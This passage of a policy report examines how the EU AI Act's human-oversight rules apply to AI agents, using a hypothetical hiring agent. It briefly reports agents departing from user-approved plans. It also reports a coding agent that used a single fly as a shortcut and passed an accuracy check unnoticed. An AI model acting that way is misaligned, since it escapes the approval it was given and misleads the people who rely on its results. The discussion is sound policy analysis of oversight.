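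Companies may struggle to tell whether their use of AI is high-risk under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, so the guidelines may have resolved some of those cases. But it is still unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational education.

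### Overseeing 300 tool calls an hour

The hiring agent makes 300 tool calls an hour, or one every 12 seconds on average. A recruiter who took ten seconds to approve each call would spend 50 minutes of every hour on approvals, mostly for requests to open a file or save a note. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively but leaves the method largely to the provider, so it doesn't require a recruiter to approve every call.

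The provider could let the agent read applications and draft assessments freely, but have the harness hold each rejection email until a recruiter has reviewed it. If the agent finishes 20 applications an hour and recommends rejecting all of them, a recruiter who spends two minutes on each would need 40 minutes to review them. That is nearly as much work as approving every tool call, but the recruiter's time goes to decisions that affect applicants.

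Whether the agent is still worth using depends on how much faster it is to check its work than to do it. If screening an application by hand takes ten minutes, a two-minute review saves 80% of the recruiter's time, while an eight-minute review saves only 20%. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that effective oversight can require so many resources that it undermines an agent's main value, its ability to work autonomously. The objection is strongest where a proper check means repeating most of the work.

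They also doubt that Article 14's requirements are feasible for agents. People would have to understand in real time what an agent is doing and be able to stop it or reverse its actions. An automatic shutdown works only if its designers anticipated the event that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to.

In the hiring case, holding the emails as drafts solves much of this problem. If the recruiter takes two minutes to notice a fault, the agent makes about ten more calls, but none of them sends a rejection. The recruiter can stop the agent, discard the drafts and start again. An agent that controls a live electricity network would be much harder to stop safely, because leaving the network as it is could cause harm.

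A recruiter with a well-designed stop button and full power to overrule the agent may still be inattentive and approve every rejection, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

### Rules as a brake or as reassurance

US President Donald Trump argued in September 2026 that rules slow innovation. In the hiring case, the provider would have to pay for testing and documentation, and the employer for reviewers. A small provider might decide that the European market isn't worth the expense. Unclear rules add to the cost, because a company that can't tell whether its agent is high-risk must either prepare for duties that may not apply or risk breaking the law.

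The EU's postponement gives this argument some support, but only where rules are unclear. Legislators delayed the duties largely because the standards weren't ready, so the delay doesn't show how companies would respond to duties they understood.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 avoids most of this cost by being voluntary, since a company can decline a commitment it finds too expensive. But that also means a customer can't count on every supplier to follow it. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models is also voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties, while those that refuse must show compliance in another way. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign and publicly opposes the code.

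The EU's legislators argue the opposite, that binding rules help adoption. Under Article 1, one purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital or bank may hesitate to buy an agent whose safeguards it can't inspect, and a legal minimum could make that purchase less risky. This argument applies the precondition claim to a whole market. Providers would also face one set of requirements across the EU instead of a different set in each country.

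However, the Act provides too little reassurance to support this argument. Regulators don't approve high-risk systems before they go on sale, and the provider usually decides whether its own system complies, because outside assessment is mandatory only in limited circumstances. The standards also leave the provider considerable discretion. For accuracy, they describe metrics and methods but set no threshold that a system must reach. Buyers therefore often have little to rely on beyond the provider's own claim that its system complies. Requiring outside audits, as Illinois's audit law does, could give buyers better reason to trust agents if the auditors were independent and tested how agents behave in use.

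### Approving every action

Anthropic objects to rules such as requiring human approval of every action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes the company's conclusion that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, and customers are likely to use them more if they have fewer approval prompts to answer. But Salerno and colleagues also found signs of approval fatigue.

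As an alternative, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, in which the user reviews and approves the agent's plan before it starts and can still interrupt later. This works best when the plan contains the important decisions. For the hiring agent, a plan might read "assess each application and reject those that don't meet the requirements". A recruiter could reasonably approve it and still disagree with half the rejections. Agents can also depart from an approved plan, as some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found.

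Anthropic's objection barely applies to the AI Act as it stands. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Even that rule covers one consequential decision rather than every tool call, and it has exceptions for policing and border control. The objection would matter more if a technical standard or a later law defined "effective oversight" as approval of each action.

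### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that adding a person to the process doesn't make an agent safe. They regard failure as normal for agents, because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either stage. Better models will fail less often, but that may make the remaining failures harder to notice.

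Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

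An overseer with a stop button would have had no reason to press it. According to Passi and Singh, people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its work, and have real control over it. Otherwise, the person in the loop mainly serves to take the blame. Passi and Singh want builders to make it easy to trace each part of an output back to the steps that produced it. Organisations that use agents should decide in advance what counts as an incident, who can halt the system, and who may demand its records.

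These proposals would add deliberate delays to work that companies want to speed up, which Passi and Singh accept as necessary for accountability. They don't measure how many failures the delays would prevent or whether companies would use agents less as a result. Their fieldwork also covers only one setting, a laboratory that exists to test agents and has more time and expertise for finding errors than an ordinary office. Passi also co-wrote two of the oversight studies discussed earlier, so these works aren't fully independent.

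Their criticism applies less to the AI Act than the phrase "human in the loop" might suggest. Article 14 covers knowledge, monitoring and control as well as intervention, and Article 26 adds training, authority and support. Deployers must also report serious incidents, which is one way of planning for failure. But the law can't easily ensure that an overseer has enough time. An employer could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority but give them 400 rejections to review in one morning.

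### Procedures and results

Some of this disagreement comes from treating all rules as if they worked the same way. A *procedural rule* prescribes a step, such as keeping logs for six months. A *results rule* requires an outcome, such as catching most wrongful rejections, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

Procedural rules are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the logs exist. But they can require work that achieves nothing, which is Anthropic's complaint about approval prompts. Their effects on performance vary widely. Keeping a log doesn't block any of an agent's actions, while approving every tool call could take up most of a reviewer's day.

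A results rule avoids prescribing useless steps, but someone has to measure the result. Suppose a regulator required recruiters who oversee an agent to catch at least 90% of its wrongful rejections. An inspector could plant known errors among the agent's decisions and count how many a recruiter caught. If the recruiter caught all 29 planted errors, the inspector could be about 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 planted errors without a miss.

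The test would also have to resemble the real work. The catch rate of Claude Code's classifier varied widely between tests, so a provider could pass or fail depending on the test. Gardhouse and colleagues give another example of performance depending on the setting. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where better models and oversight tools greatly improved the results. The same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters.

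The AI Act combines procedural rules with rules about results. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is procedural. The Act also requires that systems can be "effectively overseen" and that providers reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number or test for either. This flexibility lets a provider replace approval prompts with a better control, but it also lets a company with weak oversight claim to comply, at least until a regulator investigates.

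The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use set by the provider. If those conditions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, an agent that sends one without confirmation has arguably failed to perform. This comes close to the component claim, because control is part of the purpose against which performance is judged. However, Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and consistency, suit agents poorly, because many agent tasks have no single correct answer.

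### What adoption data can show

The surveys of companies and developers described earlier give little sign that regulation is the main obstacle to using agents. Respondents pointed instead to the quality of agents' work and the difficulty of managing what agents do.

Companies also limit and review their agents without waiting for the Act, as the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did. Such teams would only have to add what regulation requires beyond their existing practice, such as extra paperwork or longer storage of logs. A company that now runs agents without logs or reviewers would have to change much more.

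These surveys can't rule out that regulation holds back adoption. People who build agents may know little about projects that their company's lawyers stopped earlier. Pan and colleagues also excluded abandoned projects, where the effect would be easiest to see. In Cleanlab's survey, regulated companies were more likely than others to plan new oversight features, so rules may change how companies run agents. But that comparison covers only companies that already had agents in production, so it leaves out those that decided against them.

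None of this is causal evidence, because none of these surveys follows similar companies under different rules. A simple comparison of Europe with the United States wouldn't provide it either, because the two differ in much more than their AI laws, and the Act also covers American providers that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there.

Lower adoption wouldn't necessarily mean that a rule had failed. The harm from a wrongful rejection falls mostly on the applicant, and an employer may ignore it when deciding whether to pay for reviews. In an invented example, the agent saves the employer $10 per application. It wrongly rejects 2% of applicants whom a human recruiter would have kept, and each mistake costs the applicant $400. Reviewing the agent's decisions costs the employer $3 per application.

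| | Employer's saving per application | Average harm to applicants | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $10 | $8 | $2 |
| Review that catches half of the errors | $7 | $4 | $3 |
| Review that catches a quarter of the errors | $7 | $6 | $1 |

The employer does best without reviews in every case, so on these figures it wouldn't introduce them voluntarily. Requiring reviews increases the net value if reviewers catch half of the errors and reduces it if they catch a quarter, with the break-even point at 37.5%. An employer for whom the agent saves only $2 per application would stop using it if reviews were mandatory. Adoption would fall, but that employer's unreviewed agent had been causing $8 of harm for every $2 it saved.

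The new dates make a better study possible. From December 2027, researchers could compare agents just inside the high-risk category with similar ones just outside it, such as agents that rank job applicants and agents that only schedule their interviews. If use of the ranking agents grew more slowly than before while use of the scheduling agents didn't, that would suggest the duties had slowed adoption. Faster growth in use of the ranking agents would support the EU's claim that rules encourage adoption. Researchers would have to start collecting data well before the deadline, because companies may change their plans early, and some may redesign or relabel an agent to keep it out of the category. They would also need to record how many errors each kind of agent made, because they couldn't tell from the number of users alone whether the rule had done more good than harm.
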